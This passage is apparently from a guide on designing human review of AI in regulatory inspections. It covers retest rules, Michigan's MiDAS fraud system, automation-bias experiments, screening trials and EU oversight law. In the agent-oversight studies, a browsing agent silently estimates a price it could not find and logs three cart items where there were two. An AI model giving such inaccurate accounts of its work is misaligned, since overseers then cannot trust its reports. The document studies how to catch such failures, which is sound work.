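3. If there is clear evidence of an error, a retest may replace the result. The original data stay on file with a signed and dated explanation.
4. If there is no such evidence, investigate production as well. Any retests must stay within a number that a written procedure set beforehand.
5. Report every result and consider them all when deciding whether to release the batch.

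The guidance also warns against averaging a failure with later passes. If the limits are 90% to 110% of the labelled strength, results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, as do results of 80%, 85% and 105%. Both averages pass, but the first series tends to confirm that the batch is weak, while the second suggests that the measurements are unreliable.

Many of the same rules appear in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, a 1993 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The government argued that a single failing result condemned a batch unless the company could invalidate it. Barr, a drug manufacturer, counted only failures that further tests confirmed. The judge ruled that one failing result need not condemn a batch, but that the company must begin an investigation before it retests and must stop testing at a point set in advance. Citing an inspector's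 testimony, the judge wrote that passing three of four tests, or five of six, could not overcome an unexplained failure, but passing seven of eight possibly could.

The trade journal BioPharm International criticizes the ruling and the regulator's response to it for making a major problem out of a minor one. A fixed ratio is crude. A borderline batch that passes 70% of the time would pass seven retests in a row about 8% of the time, so the size of the results matters as well as the number of passes. In the FDA's example of a batch that a company might release, the first result is 89.5 and the seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1. Results so close together, and so far from the limit, make a one-off laboratory error much more plausible than seven narrow passes would. The company may release the batch only if it also finds nothing wrong in production.

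Some laboratories still skip the investigation. *FDA Warning Letter Criticises Handling of OOS Results at a Contract Laboratory* describes a November 2025 letter to an American laboratory that had relied on retests and repeatedly blamed an "unknown laboratory error".

Investigating only failures also creates bias, because an error that makes a bad batch pass may never be found. The FDA advises caution with passing results near the limit. The environmental agency could extend its random checks of cleared files to passing laboratory results.

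Suppose page 2 of the factory's laboratory report arrives and gives phosphorus as 0.56 mg/L, above the limit of 0.5. The factory blames the laboratory and offers a new sample, taken in May, with a result of 0.30. The average of the two results, 0.43, would pass, but the May sample can't show what was in the water in April. Only a retest of the original sample can show whether the April result was wrong. American rules allow 28 days to test a preserved phosphorus sample, so under those rules the laboratory would have until 12 May.

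### Asking the source instead of editing its data

When software or a data manager finds a doubtful entry in a clinical trial's data, the trial's staff normally send a *data query* to the clinic that supplied it. The clinic checks the original record, then confirms or corrects the entry, and the system stores the query with the answer.

When a data manager asks a clinic about an impossible value in a patient's record, the query should state the problem and ask the clinic to check its notes, without suggesting the answer. Suppose the record gives a blood pressure of 80 over 120. The first figure can't be lower than the second, so the clinic must have made a mistake. The data manager might assume that someone swapped the numbers and enter 120 over 80, a normal reading. But the reading in the clinic's notes might be 180 over 120, which is dangerously high.

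The agency's requests can follow the same principle:

| Recipient | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Please confirm that phosphorus was below 0.5 mg/L. | We have page 1 of 2 of your report on the sample of 14 April. Please send page 2, or tell us if you did not test phosphorus. |
| Inspector | You visited on 14 April, didn't you? | On what date did you visit, and which record shows it? |
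| Factory | Why is your ledger false? | Please send the original shift sheets for 13 to 17 April. |

Each request should also state the acceptable substitutes, the deadline, a contact and what will happen if no one replies. An AI model can draft the wording, but code should fill in the dates and document numbers from the required-evidence list. A person can then check that the draft doesn't hint at the preferred answer.

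When a correction arrives, the system should add it to the record and keep the original. If the factory's laboratory traces its impossible date of receipt to a slow clock, the record might become:

| Entry | Sample received | Added to file | Source and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 April | 20 April | Laboratory report |
| 2 | 15 April | 6 May | Laboratory's letter: its clock ran three days slow. Replaces entry 1 |

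Later calculations use entry 2. Entry 1 is still useful because the same clock probably misdated other factories' reports, and the agency can search for those reports. If each finding lists the entries it relied on, software can also identify the findings that a correction might change.

### When nobody answers

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, software that looked for signs of dishonest claims and sent questionnaires to the people it flagged. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, published on FindLaw, the software followed a decision tree that led to a finding of fraud if someone failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

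Many people had innocent reasons for not replying. An early opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, written before the two sides had exchanged evidence, describes a ten-day deadline. The questionnaires went to online benefit accounts, and people got no other notice. Some no longer used their accounts, because MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years. In some cases the system never sent the questionnaire.

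One of them was Teddy Broe, whose case appears in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency sent its messages to an account he had stopped using when his benefits ended, and charged him more than $8,000. He wrote to explain this in April 2015, but the agency took his tax refunds the next month, returning the money only after deciding in his favour in November. The agency also took Grant Bauserman's tax refund, even though he had promptly protested against a bill for $19,910. It later declared its own decision in his case "null and void".

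The questionnaire was also a poor way to request evidence. In one question, quoted in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, the agency asked "Did you intentionally provide false information" to obtain benefits, with a choice of yes or no. The questionnaire gave no reason for the suspicion, so an innocent person couldn't tell which record to correct. A neutral first request may leave out the agency's suspicions, but the person has to see the evidence and have a chance to answer it before any adverse finding.

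The US Department of Labor took the same view in September 2015, when it told Michigan that a fraud finding required a full investigation with an opportunity to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make such a finding. The district court quotes this message in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The Michigan agency had switched off automated fraud decisions about a month earlier, after staff warned that the software was finding fraud too often.

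A state audit in February 2016 found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so that figure alone cannot give the overall error rate. But the Associated Press (2017) reported that a separate case review found 93% of the computer's own determinations were wrong. Missed questionnaires caused only some of the errors. A fault in importing data also often left the system without all the information it needed, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

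The errors also overloaded the appeals system. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports the auditors' figures, which put the backlog at its largest in April 2015, when over 26,000 cases were waiting. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state. In 2023 the federal appeals court found that two supervisors were immune from the claims against them, but did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

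Silence is weak evidence when honest people often fail to reply. Suppose 5% of flagged people committed fraud, and 80% of those who did ignore the questionnaire. If half of the honest people never see it and the rest reply, the calculation used earlier for offline monitors gives a probability of about 8% that someone who doesn't reply committed fraud.

Better delivery makes silence more informative. If only 10% of honest people fail to reply, the probability rises to about 30%, which is still far from proof.

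When a deadline passes, the agency should therefore check that the request arrived and try another channel, such as telephone or letter. In its *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says that better attempts at contact had a large effect on employers' replies, though it gives no figures. If the second attempt also fails, the item remains "not obtained" and the case goes to a reviewer. Where the law requires an answer, the agency can treat silence, like a missing discharge report, as a violation of the duty to respond, but not as proof of pollution or a false ledger.

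### When to stop, and when to leave the question open

Collecting evidence until some of it supports a suspicion has the same flaw as repeating a test until it passes. Suppose a reviewer requests up to five irrelevant items, each with an independent 50% chance of appearing to support a violation. A reviewer who stops at the first item that appears to support one will find such an item in 97% of cases. The agency should instead list the items it will seek and read all of them, or at least apply the same standard for stopping whichever way the evidence points.

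The agency can stop gathering evidence early if no further evidence within its budget could change the finding. If a retest confirms the phosphorus result of 0.56 mg/L, the factory broke its permit whatever the ledger investigation shows, so the agency can issue that finding. It should keep investigating the ledger separately.

Software can apply a similar rule. A version of ADClaw that continued only when its evidence was incomplete averaged 4.4 steps, compared with 5.2 for the standard version with the same limit, and finished 12% faster. It also completed slightly more runs, but Wu and colleagues counted a run as complete if it produced a report, so this does not show that its early answers were right.

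A time limit is also necessary, because an investigator can always look for one more explanation. After the 1993 ruling, a consent order required Barr to report failing results for certain reintroduced drugs within three working days of finding the cause or 30 days of the first result, whichever came earlier. According to the Pink Sheet, the order covered failures whose cause was not established and exempted only clearly documented laboratory errors.

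An *inconclusive* finding is right when the remaining explanations would lead to different findings and no obtainable evidence can separate them. Suppose the laboratory has lost both page 2 and its electronic record and has thrown the sample away, so nobody can now measure the phosphorus in the water of 14 April. The agency should record that the sample met the limits for chemical oxygen demand and ammonia, and that the finding on phosphorus is inconclusive. It should also list what it requested, from whom, and what new evidence would reopen the case, such as a backup of the laboratory's data.

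The organisation has to decide in advance what it will do if a finding is inconclusive. A medicine manufacturer has to show that its product meets the standard, so FDA tells companies to err on the side of caution when a failure remains unexplained. An agency that accuses a factory of pollution has to prove the accusation, so it should not find a violation while doubt remains. It could still take precautions, such as requiring weekly phosphorus samples for the next two months.

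## Setting up human review that catches what the machine missed

Referral puts a case in front of a person, but a person who reads after the machine is not automatically a second check. The benefit depends on how many of the machine's own misses the reviewer catches:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{AI misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{AI missed}).$$

Suppose the AI misses 10% of faults and a reviewer working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of faults get past both. Now suppose the reviewer sees the AI's "no fault" verdict first and, reassured by it, misses 70% of the faults that the AI missed. Then 7% get past both.

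Hiding the AI's verdict from the reviewer does not guarantee the 2% joint miss rate, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. A dark photograph, for example, can hide a fault from both. If the AI misses 10% of faults, and the reviewer misses 20% overall but half of those the AI missed, both miss the same 5% of faults. A reviewer who reads only flagged files cannot catch anything in the files the AI cleared, so the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

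### How people respond to wrong advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment on this by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

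Other experiments report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, a wrong suggestion overturned an expert's initially correct judgement. That 7% is a share of all the AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. Even so, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it.

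Researchers often measure the influence of advice as

$$w = \frac{F-I}{A-I},$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. If a reviewer thinks foam covers 20% of a tank, the AI says 60% and the reviewer settles on 40%, $w$ is 0.5. Meeting good advice halfway is sensible. The trouble is that people do much the same with bad advice when they cannot tell the difference.

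People can also err by rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants sampled from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification and then received advice. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and rejected correct advice more often than that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. An agency therefore has to measure how often its own reviewers make these errors.

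An experiment in Dutch breast screening comes closest to measuring the last term of the joint-miss formula. In *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers (2026) had nine radiologists read 150 mammograms three times: once without AI, once with an overall AI risk category and marks on suspicious areas available at a click, and once with the category and marks all visible at once. The set deliberately included many cases that the AI had misjudged.

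| Cancers that radiologists missed | No AI | Category shown, marks on request | Category and marks shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI had given a low score | 73% | 80% | 88% |
| Where the AI had flagged the cancer | 20% | 16% | 19% |

The first row is based on only nine cancers, and its increases were not statistically significant. But across all 48 cases the AI misjudged, most of them healthy women with high AI scores, the radiologists' ranking accuracy fell significantly, from 38.3% without AI to 23.0% and 21.3% with it. In the cases the AI judged correctly, ranking accuracy rose from 89.9% to about 97%.

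Even without AI, the radiologists missed 73% of the cancers that the AI had missed, so much of the overlap came from the images themselves. Hiding the AI's output can remove only the rest. Hiding part of it may not help at all, since the radiologists did no better when they had to press a button to see the AI's marks but could see its risk category from the start.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task much like the agency's. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of misspelt numbers and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions shown on every screen.

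Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, and so let more errors through, than those who only had to click "incorrect". Their overall accuracy was no worse, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but the requirement is a poor choice for an agency that loses more from a missed violation than from a needless query. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts.

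### When faults are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare (Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans, quoted in Gommers). Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the effect among people who label data for AI systems. As targets became more common, the labellers missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced both kinds of error. In one study, however, pooling did not reduce misses when only 10% of the items were targets, because individuals missed more than half of the targets.

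Simple arithmetic explains why. If each of three independent reviewers misses 60% of faults, a majority of them will miss

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648,$$

or 65%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. If each misses 20%, the majority misses about 10%. For rare and serious faults, it is safer to let a single reviewer's concern trigger a further look. In the 60% example, that rule would cut misses to 22%, at the price of more false alarms.

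When an AI system sorts files by risk, faults become more common in the files it flags and rarer in the rest. The detector in the earlier example flagged 585 files, of which 15% were faulty, and left 10 faulty files among the other 9,415. A reviewer who spot-checks 50 of the unflagged files a month would come across a fault about once in 19 months, and will probably stop expecting to find any. Mixing in some files with known faults should help, and it also shows how many of them the reviewer misses.

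### Checking the work of an AI agent

When an agent has assembled a case, the reviewer has to check a long series of searches and choices as well as the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used or reviewed a web-browsing agent.

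One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. On another task, a participant believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held two.

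For the second study, the researchers designed three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants could accept the answer, reject it or say they didn't have enough information.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
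| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical, or that they could see evidence for each point. The flowchart made this mistake easy because it showed a sensible plan but not how badly the agent had carried it out.

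The third study combined the checklist with links to the agent's full log and compared it with the log alone. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

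Green ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. The agency's review screen should show a tick only where ordinary code has compared the requirement with the evidence, and mark every other requirement "not checked".

### How Swedish breast screening divides the reading

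Breast screening offers the best-tested way to share reading between AI and people. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the programme recalls a woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

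1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads those with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. Radiologists see the score from the start, but the AI's marks on the image stay hidden until the end of the reading.
4. A radiologist can ask for new images if the quality is poor, or refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists reassess it and decide together.
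5. If the software fails, two radiologists read the examination as usual. This happened 342 times.

The table adds the main results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which followed the women for cancers that appeared between screenings.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
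| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening may overstate the benefit. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings (about 82 versus 93, estimated from the reported rates), and that fall was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers may never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises the percentage without helping anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which counts against this as the main explanation. The trial's firmest finding is that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a material loss of safety.

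The radiologists were instructed to recall women the AI placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, so they did not simply follow the AI. The trial did not compare this procedure with one that hides the score, so it cannot show whether blind reading would have caught more.

According to Gommers, two radiologists and an AI system in a separate Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, each judged every examination without seeing the others' results, and if any of them raised a concern, the case went to a consensus discussion. This found nearly 7% more cancers than two radiologists alone, but required 46% more discussions. Counting only the judgments of one radiologist and the AI, the study found 4% more cancers than standard double reading, with 4% fewer recalls. One person and one machine reading independently can therefore match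 two people, at least on mammograms.

### What does not transfer to other inspections

Mammograms are unusually uniform. MASAI used one make of X-ray machine and one AI system to answer one question, while the factory's file mixes a ledger, a meter log, photographs and a laboratory report. A threshold may not transfer even within breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system needed a new threshold when 12 British sites ran it on live cases.

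The radiologists in MASAI were also specialists. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and the cancers they missed eventually appeared in a cancer registry. An environmental inspector may handle a few hundred files and rarely finds out what was missed.

A recall also leads to more tests, so it resembles a request for further evidence rather than a finding. A radiologist can recall a patient on suspicion alone, but a reviewer needs more than that to declare a violation.

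Unlike a tumour, a factory can adapt to the screening procedure. If it learned which files get only a brief look, it could arrange its records to receive a low risk score. The agency should therefore check its random sample of cleared files as thoroughly as it reads high-risk ones.

Finally, MASAI saved time by replacing two readings with one for most women, but at least one radiologist still read every examination. An agency with one reviewer per file has no second reading to cut, and the trial does not support removing that reviewer's reading.

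### The review screen

For the conflict over 14 April, the screen might take the reviewer through five steps:

| Step | The screen shows | The reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question: "Were the production lines running between 10:20 and 11:40 on 14 April?" | Reads the question |
| 2 | The original pages of the inspector's note and the ledger, side by side, with the author and date of each | Reads both |
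| 3 | What is missing: the original shift sheets for 13 to 17 April | Considers whether they could change the answer |
| 4 | Three choices: running, suspended, unable to decide | Chooses one, names the evidence relied on and writes a reason. The system locks the answer |
| 5 | The AI's answer and the passage it relied on | Keeps or changes the answer and says why. The system stores both versions |

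The question put to the reviewer has to be narrow, because someone asked to "please review this file" is likely to judge only whether the file looks reasonable. Like a request for evidence, the question must not hint at the suspected answer. Where a finding depends on a definition, the screen should have a separate question for each part of the definition. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, printing the rules below the table was not enough.

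Reviewers know that the machine refers suspicious cases, so being sent a file is itself a hint that something is wrong with it. The agency can weaken the hint by mixing in files that the AI cleared, which it needs to sample anyway. It should also vary which document appears on the left, in case reviewers give more weight to the first one they read.

Every answer should take reviewers the same effort to record. If "suspended" required a paragraph and "running" only a click, tired reviewers would choose "running" more often. A one-sentence reason is enough if it points to specific evidence that someone else can check, such as "The note records the lines running at 10:20, and the time on photograph 3 matches." A reason such as "The AI's analysis seems sound" is not enough because it doesn't point to any evidence.

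An "Unable to decide" verdict should prompt a search for more evidence. Dutch radiologists have a category for insufficient information, and they refer the woman for further tests when they use it. On the agency's screen, a reviewer who chooses "Unable to decide" would name the item that could settle the question, such as the shift sheets, and the system would draft a request for it. The screen should also distinguish requirements that the evidence contradicts from those for which nobody has found evidence. Participants in the agent studies asked for this distinction, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built it into their final display.

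### When a second person reads the case

A second reader should take the case if the first reviewer and the AI still disagree after step 5, or if the reviewer reported a problem and withdrew it after seeing the AI's answer. The AI can then add a concern by itself, but it cannot lead a reviewer to drop one without a second reading. This guards against the kind of reversal that Rosbach and colleagues observed.

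The second reader completes steps 1 to 4 without seeing the AI's answer or the first reader's. Hiding both matters equally. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (also summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*), wrong advice made people less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The agency can choose second readers at random, since Gommers found no way of pairing radiologists that consistently reduced both missed cancers and false alarms.

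If the two readers agree, their answer stands; otherwise, someone has to arbitrate. Accepting a concern whenever either reader raises one would be unfair to the factories. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of sound files, independently of the other, at least one of them will flag 9.75%, or about 965 of the 9,900 sound files in the earlier example.

In the screening programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the most experienced radiologist settled disagreements after seeing both decisions, though the second reader sometimes arbitrated. The agency should use a third person, because few people judge their own disagreements well. The arbitrator needs both readers' reasons to find where they disagree, which may be over a smudged date or the meaning of the permit. If the arbitrator cannot decide either, the case goes back for more evidence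 or ends as inconclusive.

### Whether blind reading is worth the time

Reading the evidence before seeing the AI's view may lose some of the time the AI was supposed to save. This is more of a concern in document work, where research cited by Beck and colleagues shows that people label data faster when they start from a machine's suggestion, than it is for mammograms. The radiologists in Gommers' experiment took an average of 32 seconds per examination without AI and 35 seconds with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

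The agency can estimate how much extra reviewer time is worth paying for to have files read blind, before the reviewer sees the AI's verdict. Suppose reviewers read all 10,000 files, of which 100 are faulty, and the AI misses 10 of those. Reviewers who see the verdict first catch 3 of the 10. Reviewers who read blind catch 8 if their mistakes are independent of the AI's, or 5 if they tend to miss the same faults. At €20,000 per missed fault, the 2 to 5 additional catches are worth €40,000 to €100,000, or €4 to €10 per file. If a half-hour review costs €40, blind reading pays for itself when it adds less than about 3 minutes per file in the 5-catch case, or 7.5 minutes in the 8-catch case.

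In that time, a reviewer could read one line of a laboratory report or look at one photograph, but could not rebuild the whole case from scratch. The agency should therefore apply blind reading to the questions that could change a finding, and let reviewers start from the AI's summary for background such as the site's history. It also has time for only 400 reviews a month, so it cannot read every file blind.

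Gommers describes a less demanding arrangement used in PRAIM, a German screening study. The AI labelled examinations that it classified as normal with high confidence. For examinations it flagged as suspicious, the radiologist decided first without seeing the AI's marks, and the AI showed its findings only if the radiologist had decided against a recall. An agency could copy this handling of suspicious cases but should leave out the "normal" labels, because a reassuring label on a faulty file is what raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 7%.

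## Dividing responsibility between machine, reviewer and organisation

Once a reviewer has answered the question on the screen, somebody still has to have the authority to close the case. An agency should settle in advance which acts belong to code, an AI model, a reviewer or a senior official. For wastewater files, the division might be:

| Act | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the required evidence | Senior official, advised by specialists | An item left off the list goes unnoticed in every file |
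| Extract facts | AI model, with code checking its quotations | Scans and prose need a model, but models sometimes invent values |
| Compare items | Code for numbers and dates, AI model for prose | Code gives the same answer every time |
| Flag a problem | Code, AI model or reviewer | A needless flag costs one review, and a missed fault can cost far more |
| Clear a file | Code, if there is no hard stop and tests support the limit; otherwise a reviewer | People cannot read everything, but an untested limit hides faults |
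| Override a flag | Reviewer, with a written reason | The answer may lie outside the file, in a telephone call or a site visit |
| Change a threshold | Senior official | One change affects thousands of files |
| Issue an adverse finding | Official with the legal power, on a reviewer's recommendation | The factory can appeal, so a person must be able to defend the finding |
| Stop an activity | Senior official, or a deputy on call | A wrong stop is expensive, and so is a late one |

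Only a few people may remove a doubt from a file, though anyone may add one. Agencies are most likely to break this rule when they change the threshold for flagging files, because the change looks like a technical adjustment. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, one threshold change let through 17 more faulty files, as many as if a reviewer had mistakenly dismissed 17 valid flags. The manager of the review queue should not change the threshold alone, because fewer flags make the manager's own figures look better.

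### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them. Its rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse outputs, and stop the system safely. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, and the article sets no limit on how many errors overseers may miss.

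Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but only when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

The deployer's duties are in *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission. A deployer has to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
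- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk as the Act defines it;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell people when one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III helps to make decisions about them.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs for most inspection work. If the factory can appeal against the April finding a year later, the agency needs the logs until that appeal is over. Proof of oversight is also often weak. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisation chart. A chart names the person responsible but does not show that they have ever opened a file or overruled the system.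 Records of review times and reversed outputs would be better evidence.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, so organisations have a clearer idea of their duties than of how to demonstrate compliance.

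Many inspection systems will fall outside these rules. Annex III covers credit checks on individuals but not on companies, so it probably doesn't cover Erste Bank's corporate loan checker. It probably doesn't cover the environmental agency's software either, unless a law enforcement authority used it to judge the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation, which is a listed use. For factories, the July regulation clarified that AI intended only for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety is not a "safety component". A camera that checks paint for scratches is therefore not high-risk on that ground, but a system meant to stop a press when a worker's hand comes near could be high-risk.

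The same regulation weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but they no longer have to ensure that staff do.

### When a signature is not a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, whatever the risk class of the system. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A contract, explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards can justify an exception. Because the right belongs to individuals, it would help a European benefit claimant facing a fraud accusation generated by software like Michigan's MiDAS, but not a company that owns a factory.

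Adding a human reviewer at the end does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidance from European regulators calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. A fraud score that officials almost always follow could also count as an automated decision.

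Simple arithmetic often shows whether reviewers have enough time to review each file properly. The agency's staff can manage 400 half-hour reviews a month, or 200 hours. If they had to approve all 10,000 files, they would have 72 seconds for each, which is too short to examine a laboratory report, a ledger and eight photographs.

Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make most solely automated decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

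### Conflicting evidence in American audits

Unlike the AI Act, which regulates systems, American audit standards have a rule for weighing two documents that disagree. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for audits of listed companies, requires an auditor whose sources are inconsistent to do the further work needed to resolve the inconsistency and determine its effect on the rest of the audit. The auditor must also document significant information that contradicts the final conclusion.

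Under rules like these, the agency could accept the inspector's note but would still have to keep the ledger in the file. It would also have to recheck anything else that relied on the ledger, such as the company's monthly summary.

In 2024 the board amended its standards to cover *technology-assisted analysis*, the use of software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which means the 2026 accounts onwards for companies that report by calendar year. When auditors use set criteria to select items for investigation, they must now consider whether the items contradict the original risk assessment or point to a new risk, as well as check whether each item is an error.

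Another amendment covers electronic information that a company received from an outside source and then gave to the auditor. The auditor has to understand how the company received and handled the information, and either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that should prevent changes. The factory's copy of its own electricity data should be checked in the same way. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion even if software does some of this work.

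### Europe's draft rules for AI in medicine factories

European medicines inspectors and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, have drafted much more specific rules. *Annex 22* would add to Europe's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) and cover *critical* uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025.

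Under the draft, a manufacturer testing a model that classifies items should log the model's confidence in each answer, where applicable. The model should have a confidence threshold so that it answers only when suitable. Where confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model report "undecided". The manufacturer only has to consider this option, and it would not catch confident mistakes, such as those of the vision models that gave wrong answers with confidence above 0.99.

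The draft's "no decrease" rule is more demanding. A model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must know how well its people perform now, and few organisations do. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within eight percentage points takes roughly 100 items known to be faulty.

#### Less testing in exchange for more human review

The draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The description of the model's intended use must then state that person's responsibility, and the manufacturer must keep records of the reviews and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. The person may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the model was tested.

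In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade and considers the human side harder. Most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

Bhandari also describes a case in which checking every output failed to catch a pattern of errors. A manufacturer used an AI tool to classify the risk of deviations, and its quality team approved each classification. A periodic review then found that every deviation from one site had been rated medium or low, though some should have been high. The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words from the training data, such as "sterile", were missing, the model gave a low or medium rating.

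Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it. Suppose that 10% of deviations at a typical site are high-risk. One medium rating says nothing, but the chance of 40 in a row without a high one is

$$0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%.$$

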